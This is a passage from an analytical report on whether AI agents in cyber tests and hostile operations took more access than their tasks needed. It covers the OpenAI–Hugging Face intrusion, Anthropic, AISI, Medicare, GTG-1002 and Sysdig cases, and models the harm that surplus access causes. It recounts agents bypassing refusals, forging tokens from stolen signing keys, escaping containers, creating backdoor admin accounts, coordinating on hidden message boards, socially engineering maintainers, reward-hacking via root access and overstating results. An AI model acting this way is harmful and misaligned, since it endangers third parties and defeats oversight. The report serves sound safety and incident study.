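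| | OpenAI's report | Hugging Face's timeline, as others describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines under full control | At least one | 11 |
| Clusters with administrator rights | One, plus a privileged pod in another | Two within one second, then access to most of those with the same set-up |
| Data read with forged identity tokens | A 731 MB benchmark file from a user's account | Only the agents' own private datasets |

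"At least one" machine is compatible with 11. The 41 workers are a separate count, since several workers can run on one machine. OpenAI's description of the clusters is less consistent. It mentions administrator-equivalent access to a single connected cluster in one passage and administrative access across multiple clusters in another. Elsewhere it calls the access "administrator-equivalent" but "read-only", although an administrator can normally change things. OpenAI may be describing what the agents did with a powerful credential, whereas Hugging Face describes what the credential allowed. That would explain much of the difference, and Hugging Face's version is the better guide to how much access the agents had.

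The disagreement about forged tokens is more serious. The agents had stolen a signing key that let them forge identity tokens Hugging Face's systems would accept. Delinea reports that the agents used the forged tokens only to read their own datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used one to download a private CyberGym file from a user's account. Unless the agents controlled that account, the reports conflict, and in OpenAI's version the stolen key gave the agents access to someone else's data.

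### Signs of restraint

The agents did much less damage than their access allowed. According to Delinea, every destructive request they sent to Hugging Face's cloud services was a dry run, which checks whether an account has permission for an action but doesn't carry it out. They read an internal database without changing it, and Hugging Face's network logs showed no bulk copying from it. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym.

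The agents' choice of datasets is the best evidence that they had a narrow aim. They had administrator rights over several clusters and could presumably have read a lot of other customers' data, but the five datasets they opened were the ones that seemed relevant to the test.

The dry runs are more ambiguous. They avoided harm, but they also showed the agents what their stolen credentials could do. An agent trying only to read benchmark files had no obvious need to know whether it could delete or shut down parts of Hugging Face's cloud systems. It may have been testing whether a credential worked, or finding out how much access it had in case that became useful.

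Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of bulk copying in the logs that Hugging Face reviewed doesn't mean that nothing left its systems. OpenAI reports that agents took private benchmark files and put stolen production Secrets on public repositories so that other agents could collect them. They also altered a private code repository, proposed a change to it and triggered an automated process that ran their code. The change never reached Hugging Face's published software.

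A lack of damage is weak evidence that the agents took only the access they needed. An agent looking for benchmark files gains nothing by deleting a customer's model, so it might leave the model alone even if it took every password it found. We also don't know when the agents would have stopped on their own, because Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

### Trained to persist

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model that the company never intended to release, according to Wijk and colleagues. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, but it had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

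The internal model carried out the main chain of break-ins, and the Sol agents did not get nearly as far. One Sol agent checked that some exposed user credentials worked and created a repository. Another ran commands on a dataset worker and obtained temporary credentials for the underlying machine. It then tried to get broader Kubernetes listings and Secrets but was denied access. Two others read small parts of private datasets. In OpenAI's description, no Sol agent gained administrator rights over a cluster.

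The refused requests show that at least one Sol agent tried to get more access, so the model's reach was narrower partly because its attempts failed. There were also far fewer Sol agents, which gave the model fewer chances to succeed.

Sol agents seem to have been less likely than internal-model agents to join the attack. OpenAI searched for transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board and gave Wijk and colleagues 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, about 35 of the 122 joined (29%), compared with about 665 of the 1,074 internal-model agents (62%). These rates are rough because the figures behind them are rounded and the two groups may have found the board at different times.

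Persistence helps explain why agents took so much access. An agent that rarely gives up on an impossible task will keep trying new routes. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board and join the attack when their tasks were harder and they had done more reasoning.

OpenAI also found cases where training had rewarded agents for taking access that nobody had meant to give them. One agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the test site offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, gave itself root, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model.

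A habit could form this way, but the agent in this example was rewarded for gaining more privileges when the ordinary route failed, and it used its new access immediately. No agent in OpenAI's examples was rewarded for collecting credentials it had no use for.

Agents had used exposed credentials to get around obstacles before July. On 13 May, an agent that couldn't find a protein database file used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for it. On 26 May, agents in unrelated work used six more exposed credentials to create a repository, and one of the agents set up a web relay. OpenAI found no evidence linking this activity to the July break-in.

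On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory, and one used them to create a permanent account. Creating a permanent account looks more like preparation for later use than a quick response to a setback. Agents kept using their administrator access until the system failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

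These earlier cases involved different tasks, so together they are better evidence of a pattern than the July attack alone. But OpenAI found them by searching its records for misbehaviour, so they don't show how often a blocked agent leaves exposed credentials alone. Persistence training is also untested as an explanation. The internal model had extra training in collaboration too, and it trained while agents already had an unauthorised message board and internet access. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to compare models that differed only in persistence training.

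### Seven hundred agents that shared what they found

The 700 attackers are closer to one very large run than to 700 independent tests of whether an agent overreaches, because they copied each other's methods, shared credentials and took assignments from coordinating agents. Their participation rate depends on which agents we count. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face, and many of the others may never have found the board.

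Sharing also makes it sensible to collect more. Suppose a credential takes one step to copy and has a 0.1% chance of saving an agent 40 steps. Its expected saving for a lone agent is 0.04 steps, so the agent should leave it. If the agent posts it on a board where each of 700 agents has the same chance of benefiting, the expected saving across the group is 28 steps. Agents that care about the group's progress would then copy many credentials that they don't expect to use themselves. (Detection could also set all 700 back, which would count against collecting.)

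Wijk and colleagues found that the agents cared about the group, or at least acted as if they did. They were generally inclined to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A credential that its finder never used may therefore have been essential to another agent, so an investigator counting unused credentials would have to check whether any agent in the group tried them.

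The test conditions limit what we can learn from the case about agents in ordinary use. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions from its commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The new set-up changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the instructions. OpenAI measured whether agents broke into systems, and an agent that does so less often might still take as many credentials each time.

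The counts of machines, clusters and keys come mainly from the two companies. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its main findings, but the extent of the compromise was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. They mostly studied behaviour and reasoning, using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a word or part of one.)

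Wijk and colleagues couldn't read all the material in six days, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries may make an agent's reasons for taking a credential seem more sensible than they were.

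## Other recorded intrusions by AI agents

The Hugging Face attack may have been unusual because of the persistence training, impossible tasks and message board behind it. Other recorded break-ins involved different models and conditions, so they can help show whether the same pattern recurs. In some, nobody meant the agent to attack a real system, while in others a hostile person used it to do so.

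Each case below gets one of three labels. *Surplus shown* means the agent obtained access that its apparent objective clearly didn't require. *Surplus not shown* means the published account describes the access and none of it clearly exceeds the objective. *Cannot be told* means the objective or the access is too vague to compare. The labels are based on what the agent could have known at the time. In hindsight, anything an agent took from a company that never held its target would be surplus, so several cases would be labeled *surplus shown* without revealing much about the agent.

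### Security tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model broke into a total of three real organisations. The tests used environments from Irregular, which also ran the MegaCorp experiments. Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

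The most serious incident involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took application and infrastructure credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real but carried on.

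A database is a reasonable place to look for a flag, and the credentials may have given the model access to it. But Anthropic doesn't say how many credentials the model took, how many it used, or whether it kept collecting them after it reached the database, so we can't tell whether it took more than it needed. The four runs also shared a misleading company name, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

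In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions naming a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, but eventually found a free email provider that worked.

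This resembles the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, but every resource had a specific use in the plan. Anthropic doesn't report that the model went back for the money once it had an email address, which an agent with a general drive to acquire things might have done.

The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. Claude hadn't known the company existed and thought the scanners were scripted parts of the test. This was a very broad way to collect credentials, because the code was written to send them from any machine that ran it, although Claude had expected only the fictional company to run it. We don't know whether the code also collected credentials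 from the other 14 systems.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application, partly by reading credentials from an exposed page. It later noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Scanning alone gives no access, so the access described is fairly narrow and is not shown to exceed what the task needed. The model gave up working access voluntarily, which is a good sign. But it stopped because the company was real, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have stopped collecting credentials in a network it still believed was simulated.

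Anthropic was looking for runs that reached the internet, so its count of six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) doesn't measure how often Claude took more access than it needed. Reviewers had no reason to flag a run in which Claude took every stored password in a simulated company but stayed inside the simulation.

Google's Gemini also got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site BZH (2026). BZH calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic dates its own earliest incidents to April. Without the test's exact objective or a list of what Gemini took, we can't tell whether it took more than the task needed. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* (2026) reports that Irregular plans a white paper on the recent incidents, which may fill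 some of these gaps.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
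|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is wide, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and giving instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed. AISI says most of the activity came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

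That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people harmful files and planted instructions where other people's AI coding tools might follow them.

If this had worked, the agent could have gained access to the machines of anyone who ran the code, which is far more access than a task on a simulated network required. But the most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. Surplus access includes only what an agent obtains, so a fair study would also record attempts. Otherwise, an agent that tries to compromise a public project and fails can score the same as one that never tries.

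Agents again seem to have taken wider routes because the task was difficult. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the range without going beyond the intended scope. But in some runs the agent went beyond that scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Those runs come closest to the missing experiment, in which the agent knows a narrow route. They would be strong evidence of a habit if the agent ignored a narrow route it expected to work, but weak evidence if it had tried that route and got stuck.

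AISI also saw some restraint, in that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. But the incident summary concerns actions on the live internet, so it doesn't show which credentials the agents took inside the ranges, or whether they took more than they needed. An agent could have taken every password in the simulated network during one of the 112 runs without an incident.

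### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* adds that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data. The portal refused the agent's request for information, and the agent found a way around the refusal.

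Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent also visited three other government sites, but officials told BOL News that this access was authorised and covered only public information. None of these accounts mentions stolen passwords, administrator rights or movement into other systems. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence so far of a broader compromise.

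This is the narrowest of the cases without a hostile operator. The agent broke the rules, but only at the one site that apparently held the data it needed, and nothing shows that it took more than its task needed. The main uncertainty is how many files it opened. If the answer was in one table and the agent downloaded everything on the portal, it took much more data than necessary, even if it never accessed a password.

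Australia's systems didn't detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August and notified the government on 10 September. If OpenAI hadn't found it, the case might never have become public.

### GTG-1002 and credentials sorted by privilege

When a hostile operator directs an agent, it is harder to judge whether the agent took more access than its task needed, because outsiders rarely see the orders, as with Volt Typhoon. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own.

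Once the operators gave permission, Claude collected credentials systematically. It queried internal services, took certificates from configuration files and tried the credentials it found across the network. It worked out which services and privileges each credential gave access to.

An agent trying to use as little access as possible would still have to sort credentials by privilege, so sorting them doesn't show that it prefers powerful ones. How the agent used the list matters more. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in with a stolen credential, copied scrambled passwords and account details, and picked out the high-privilege accounts. It then created a new account as a way back in.

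The new account was probably part of the job. Copying the database once didn't require a way back in, but Anthropic says the group seems to have passed lasting access to other teams after it had the intelligence it wanted. The broad collection may have been part of the job too. Without the operators' full instructions or a count of the credentials, we can't tell whether the agent took more than it needed.

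The operators reviewed the stolen credentials and had to approve access to especially sensitive systems. These checks limited what Claude used more than what it collected. In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and downloaded the full results before a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing them and approving which data to exfiltrate.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. Claude kept files listing the credentials it had harvested, but counting from them would give too high a figure, as with ARTEMIS's notes.

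There is also some doubt about how much Claude decided for itself. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but outside researchers questioned that estimate in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). If the operators gave more detailed directions than Anthropic thinks, the pattern of collection is evidence of their choices more than Claude's.

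### A short chain to one database

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), from the cloud security company Sysdig, describes the best candidate for a narrow intrusion under a hostile operator. It took place on 10 May 2026 and ended with the theft of an internal database. Most of the credentials taken led directly to the next step of the attack.

| Credential | Where the intruder found it | What it opened |
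|---|---|---|
| Two cloud keys | The first machine | A cloud store of secrets |
| A private login key | The store of secrets | A gateway server |
| A database password | The gateway server | The internal database |
| Another private key | The gateway server | No reported use |

One of the five credentials has no reported use, so the surplus in hindsight is 20%, or 40% if one cloud key would have been enough. Both figures are well below the 99% upper limit for the Secret at Hugging Face, but much of the difference comes from how the victims stored their keys.

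The intruder's access to the secrets store is more informative. It listed the names of the secrets, then fetched a login key it had picked from the list, whereas the agents at Hugging Face went through every Secret in the cluster. The intruder requested the key 12 times in 22 seconds. Clark calls these requests redundant, so counting each one separately would overstate what the intruder took.

On the gateway, the agent searched more widely, looking for saved passwords, keys and settings files. Above one group of commands it left a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". The comment sounds speculative, but the same search turned up the database password. A broad search was reasonable because the agent apparently had no other way forward at that point. The unused private key is harder to explain, since we don't know whether the agent read it before or after finding the password.

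The agent then listed the database's tables, and eight seconds later it copied one named "credential". It then requested six tables, including those for users and for keys to other services. Those credentials were part of the objective if the operator wanted the database, but surplus if the operator wanted only the stored messages. The evidence doesn't show that the agent took more than it needed to reach the database, except perhaps for the one key.

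Most of Clark's evidence that an AI agent was in control comes from the final 113 seconds of the attack, on the gateway. A person or an ordinary script could have taken the first cloud keys about an hour earlier, so the choices made on the gateway are the safest evidence about the agent. (Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the times he lists span 69 minutes.)

### More access than the extortion needed

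Sysdig's next case is the clearest example of an agent taking more than its task needed. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that extorted the owner of a production database. The agent started on a different machine, a server running Langflow, which is software for building AI applications. There it looked for keys to AI services, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It also copied Langflow's database, took more credentials from a file store and arranged for the server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes.

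The agent then logged in to its main target as the database's most powerful user. Sysdig didn't see how the agent got that login, so nothing it collected on the first server is known to have helped. Some of it may still have been part of the task, since cloud keys and wallets are worth money to a criminal and the operator may have asked for them. The Langflow server also seems to have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted there and files held in a "jail", so the amount the agent collected partly reflects how much bait was there.

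The agent's actions on the second server are stronger evidence. Its database login already let it encrypt and delete the data. Before doing either, it created an administrator account for itself in the configuration service that used the database. It also spent about eight minutes checking whether it could get from the database into the underlying machine, apparently without success. It then used the database login to encrypt 1,342 configuration items and delete whole databases.

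The agent gained administrator rights in the configuration service when it already had enough access for the extortion. The extra rights were unnecessary in hindsight and also judging by what the agent knew at the time. But this one operation doesn't show that the model habitually takes surplus access. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, and the operator might have told it to create a spare account in case the victim changed the database password.

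Other attacks more closely resemble the escalation to administrator rights at Hugging Face. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* describes an intruder in November 2025 who used AI to gain full control of a cloud account and moved through 19 identities. Plushcap's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* summarises another Sysdig case, in which an agent went from one application to control of a whole Kubernetes cluster. Neither case shows whether the intruder took more access than the task needed, because the operators may have wanted the whole account or cluster.

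### How far the pattern recurs

| Case | Apparent objective | Access taken | Access used | Main gap in the record | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Find a flag | Credentials and a database | Unclear | Number and order of credentials | Cannot be told |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Find a flag | A security company's credentials | Entered more of its systems | What the other 14 systems gave up | Cannot be told |
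| Anthropic, research model | Find a flag | One company's application | The application, until the model stopped | What the exposed credentials opened | Not shown |
| Google, Gemini | Complete a security test | Three companies' systems | Unclear | Exact objective and credentials | Cannot be told |
| AISI | Solve a cyber range | Little outside the range | Accounts the agents had created | Credentials taken inside the range | Cannot be told |
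| Medicare | Answer questions about health spending | Non-public files on one portal | Opened the files | Number of files | Not shown |
| GTG-1002 | Gather intelligence | Passwords, certificates and a new account | Tried credentials across the network | Instructions and counts | Cannot be told |
| Sysdig, May 2026 | Copy a database | Five credentials and the database | Four of the five | Instructions | Not shown, except perhaps one key |
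| Sysdig, JADEPUFFER | Extort a database's owner | Many credentials, and administrator rights | The database login | Instructions and origin of that login | Shown |

Agents often searched more widely when something blocked them. Opus 4.7 and the research model couldn't reach their targets, the Medicare agent was refused, and many of AISI's agents had a faulty prompt. Models from two companies repeated this part of the Hugging Face pattern. The behaviour is more consistent with looking for a route that works than with a general drive to gain access. A trained habit of persistence would also produce it.

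In the published accounts of the other accidental cases, no agent gained administrator rights over several clusters. Those agents may have been more restrained, or they may have had less time, fewer partners or better-protected victims. The broadest credential collection outside Hugging Face happened under hostile operators, who had their own reasons to want the credentials.

### Why narrow break-ins stay hidden

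We can't estimate from these cases how often agents take surplus access, because incidents usually become public when an agent goes far enough for someone to notice. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 break-ins and take surplus access in 50 of them. If half of those 50 become public, but only 1% of the other 950 do, we would hear of 25 break-ins with surplus access and 9 or 10 without. Agents would have taken surplus access in about 72% of the known cases but only 5% of all break-ins.

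METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more. The list doesn't include the number of uneventful runs, so it can't be used to calculate how often such incidents occur.

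METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both. But neither score measures whether an agent took more access than its task needed, and many of the incidents weren't break-ins. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report, so the selection could leave out very bad cases as well as uneventful ones.

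Reports on criminals and spies have a similar bias. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In a statement quoted by WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic said the cases it shares "aren't typical misuse" and described them as the most notable and novel it had found. The press then selects from these cases. CyberScoop (2026), for example, opened its coverage with an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

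Anthropic (2026) also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is far larger than a few case studies, but it has the same selection problem, because an operator whose agent quietly took one file may never have been banned.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming assistants. It found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severe misreporting of success in about 2%. Because these are rates from ordinary use, they can be compared between models or over time. However, they cover only programming, and neither measures how many credentials an agent took.

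METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would help explain why agents misbehave, but researchers would also need records of runs in which nothing went wrong to estimate how often agents take more access than their task needs.

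Anthropic has a large collection of such runs in its 141,006 test records, and it was discussing with METR a review that would include access to all transcripts of the incidents. If METR could also draw 300 break-ins at random from the full collection, it could compare what each agent took with what it needed to find its flag. If no agent in the sample took more than it needed, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of excess taking would be about 1%. A much higher rate would also be useful, because the sample would include agents that took one password, found the flag and stopped.

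## How surplus access widens harm to others

The harm from unneeded access depends on what happens to that access afterwards. Reach is what an agent could touch, while realised harm is what somebody loses, such as a deleted file, a stolen record or a week spent rebuilding servers. Reach can be much greater than realised harm. For example, OpenAI's agents held administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's clusters but opened only five customer datasets.

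Surplus access can still cause harm later. The agent may make a mistake on a machine it didn't need to touch, or use the extra access for a new subgoal. Someone else may obtain the credentials. And an owner who discovers the intrusion has to replace every credential the agent saw, even if nobody misuses any of them.

### Three machines or two hundred

Suppose a task requires an agent to work on 3 machines in a network of 200. Three ordinary credentials would open those machines, but the agent takes an administrator credential that works on all 200. Each time it works on a machine, there is a 0.1% chance that it makes a damaging error, such as overwriting a database. Then

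expected number of machines damaged by error = machines touched × chance of error on each

The expected number of damaged machines is 3 × 0.001 = 0.003 if the agent touches only the three machines, and 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 if it touches all 200. If the errors are independent, the chance of damaging at least one machine rises from 0.3% to 18%. If the agent instead sends one command to all 200 machines, that command may have a 0.1% chance of damaging them all. The expected number is still 0.2, but the worst outcome is much more likely.

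The formula uses the number of machines the agent touches, not the number it could touch. So an agent that holds the administrator credential but works on only three machines has the same expected damage from errors, 0.003, as an agent with three ordinary credentials.

The choice of credential affects the expected damage from a leak and the time the owner spends checking machines after an intrusion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an outsider obtains the agent's credentials, and that the outsider would damage half the machines they open. The expected damage from a leak is 0.01 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.015 machines with the ordinary credentials and 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1 machine with the administrator credential. If the owner discovers the intrusion and spends two hours checking each machine within reach, the checks take 6 hours with the ordinary credentials and 400 hours with the administrator credential.

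| What the agent takes and does | Damaged by its errors | Damaged after a leak | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary credentials, touches 3 machines | 0.003 | 0.015 | 6 |
| Administrator credential, touches 3 machines | 0.003 | 1 | 400 |
| Administrator credential, touches 200 machines | 0.2 | 1 | 400 |

The leak figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. For the careful agent in the second row, the chance of a leak would have to fall below 0.003% before its own errors became the larger risk.

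### Mistakes far from the task

A fixed error rate probably underestimates how often an agent makes mistakes on machines outside its task, because it has less information about them, including who owns them and what they do.

Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes one of AISI's July runs, in which a Mythos 5 agent could not get into its simulated target and searched GitHub for names from the fictional network. It found a developer whose project name contained one of the keywords, and from there a second developer whose public email address shared a term with the network's records. The agent concluded that both developers were part of the exercise, though neither had any connection to it. It had no stolen access to their systems at that point, so the run is evidence of mistaken identity rather than of surplus access.

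Suppose the error rate stays at 0.1% on the three machines the task needs but is 1% on the other 197. Touching all 200 then damages about 2 machines on average, about ten times as many as if the rate were 0.1% on all of them.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on where it happens. In another run, malicious code from a Mythos 5 agent ran in at least 53 containers (isolated compartments for running programs) belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. GitHub built those containers to run code it doesn't trust, and according to Chaos Labs, the agent didn't compromise the systems underneath. The same code would have been much more dangerous on an administrator's workstation.

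### When spare access serves a new subgoal

An agent's subgoals change as it works, especially when it gets stuck. An agent that holds a powerful credential can act on a new idea immediately, while one with only three ordinary credentials first has to find a way in and may give up. Access causes no errors if it stays unused, but nobody knows in advance whether it will. If there is a 10% chance that a setback sends the agent to 20 more machines, the administrator credential adds 2 to the expected number of machines touched and 0.002 to the expected number damaged.

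The agents that attacked Hugging Face used outsiders' accounts in this way. By 9 July they had the login for an account on a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The login had leaked onto a public text-sharing site, and the account's owner had no reported part in the test. Over the next four days, the agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in the account.

The agents also used the outside account against OpenAI. One agent tried to make its target machine run software that the agent controlled. It got Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, to store a doctored software bundle from that account under the name of a trusted one. This would have helped one agent with one task, but any other job that requested the trusted bundle could have received the doctored version. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

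Agents used four accounts on four outside services, two of which were read-only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of a broader effect on those services or their other users.

The agents also ran part of the attack from a customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing company. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Modal said the customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's platform was not compromised. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the container was connected to CyberGym, the project behind the benchmark.

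The account holders may have lost little, but the agents used their property to attack somebody else. Hugging Face's investigators found the Organization 1 account in their own records. Before anyone knew that AI agents were responsible, the account's owner could easily have looked like a suspect.

### What one agent leaves, another can use

Credentials can also end up with someone who has nothing to do with the original task. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its login tokens and used it to forge an administrator's token. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens, all left by earlier agents in a part of Artifactory that was readable without a login. The new agents decrypted the key, forged another token and regained administrator access.

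They then gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters and credentials for several other internal services. They used these to set up public entry points in OpenAI's cloud systems, which may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents also read 956 secrets that afternoon, including some belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool.

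The agents that recovered the key benefited from what the earlier model's agents had collected, and didn't need that model's persistence training to do so. On the same day, other agents got in another way, by exploiting a publicly known flaw to break out of a container, and moved through the connected systems. Without the key, the agents that recovered it might also have found another route, though probably not as quickly.

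In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards. Each administrator account was another way back into the system. Deleting the accounts alone wouldn't have been enough, because anyone with a working signing key could have forged a new administrator token without an account.

In a simpler example from AISI's runs, a Mythos 5 agent put the access token for a GitHub account it had created into a public post. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used one of its repositories as a message board, although the runs were supposed to be isolated from each other. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also found the token. It then signed up for six services that direct internet traffic, to try to make a malicious server on its test machine reachable from outside, according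 to the technology site Noqta, but the server never worked.

Accounts differ on why the token was public. Pignati's *Not an Isolated Case* (2026) says the agent leaked it as part of the set-up it used to control its own tools. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says the agent leaked it deliberately so that others could reuse it. Deliberate sharing would tell us more about the agent's tendencies, but the risk to outsiders is the same either way, because a stranger could have found the post as easily as another agent could. If a hundred parties each have an independent 1% chance of finding a public token, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will.

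Nobody lost an account in this case, because the token belonged to an account that an agent had created for itself. If the post had contained a company's administrator token, it would have given control of the company's machines to whoever read it first.

### Replacing everything the agent saw

After an agent reads a credential, the owner usually can't rule out that a copy exists elsewhere, because the agent may have saved it in a file, posted it or passed it on. The safe assumption is that every credential the agent read is stolen, so the amount of cleanup depends on which credentials it read and hardly at all on which it used.

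At Hugging Face, two of the 136 keys in the Secret are known to have led to the next steps of the intrusion, but all 136 needed replacing. At fifteen minutes each, that would take 34 hours, and replacing the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI would take 239 hours, though real times vary widely. Delinea points out that changing a signing key can break every system that relies on it, so companies have to coordinate the change and tend to put it off.

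Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to change their access tokens and review recent account activity. Most of those users had presumably lost nothing, but if 100,000 of them each spent five minutes following the advice, it would take them over 8,000 hours in total.

OpenAI wiped the machines it knew agents had compromised. It also began rebuilding the affected cluster, its Kubernetes environment, a database and the storage behind them. We can't attribute all of this work to surplus access, because even an intruder that takes only what it needs leaves machines that the owner can't trust. Surplus access adds to the work because the owner must also check credentials and machines that it would otherwise have had no reason to check.

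Checking the records also takes time. AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages from its 122 runs, then began searching older tests for similar behaviour. According to Pignati, it had rescanned about 40,000 runs and four million messages by August. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted.

### How the victim's design sets the reach

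Two agents with the same habits can gain very different amounts of access, depending on how the victim stores its credentials. According to Delinea, a flaw that lets an intruder read a system's files makes possible at least as much damage as the credentials stored there would allow. A company can estimate that minimum before a break-in by counting the credentials.

Suppose Hugging Face had divided its 136 keys equally among eight stores, each with its own access rule. An agent that opened one store would have seen 17 keys, and an agent that needed two keys from different stores would have seen 34. This helps only if access to one store doesn't also give access to the others, and an agent with full control of the cluster could have opened all eight.

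The owner of the 200 machines could similarly reduce the expected damage from a leak, even if the agent behaves no better, by replacing the shared administrator credential with ten that each cover 20 machines. If the three machines the task needs are in one group, the agent's reach falls from 200 machines to 20, and the expected damage falls from 1 machine to 0.1. If they are in three different groups, the agent can reach 60 machines and the expected damage is 0.3.

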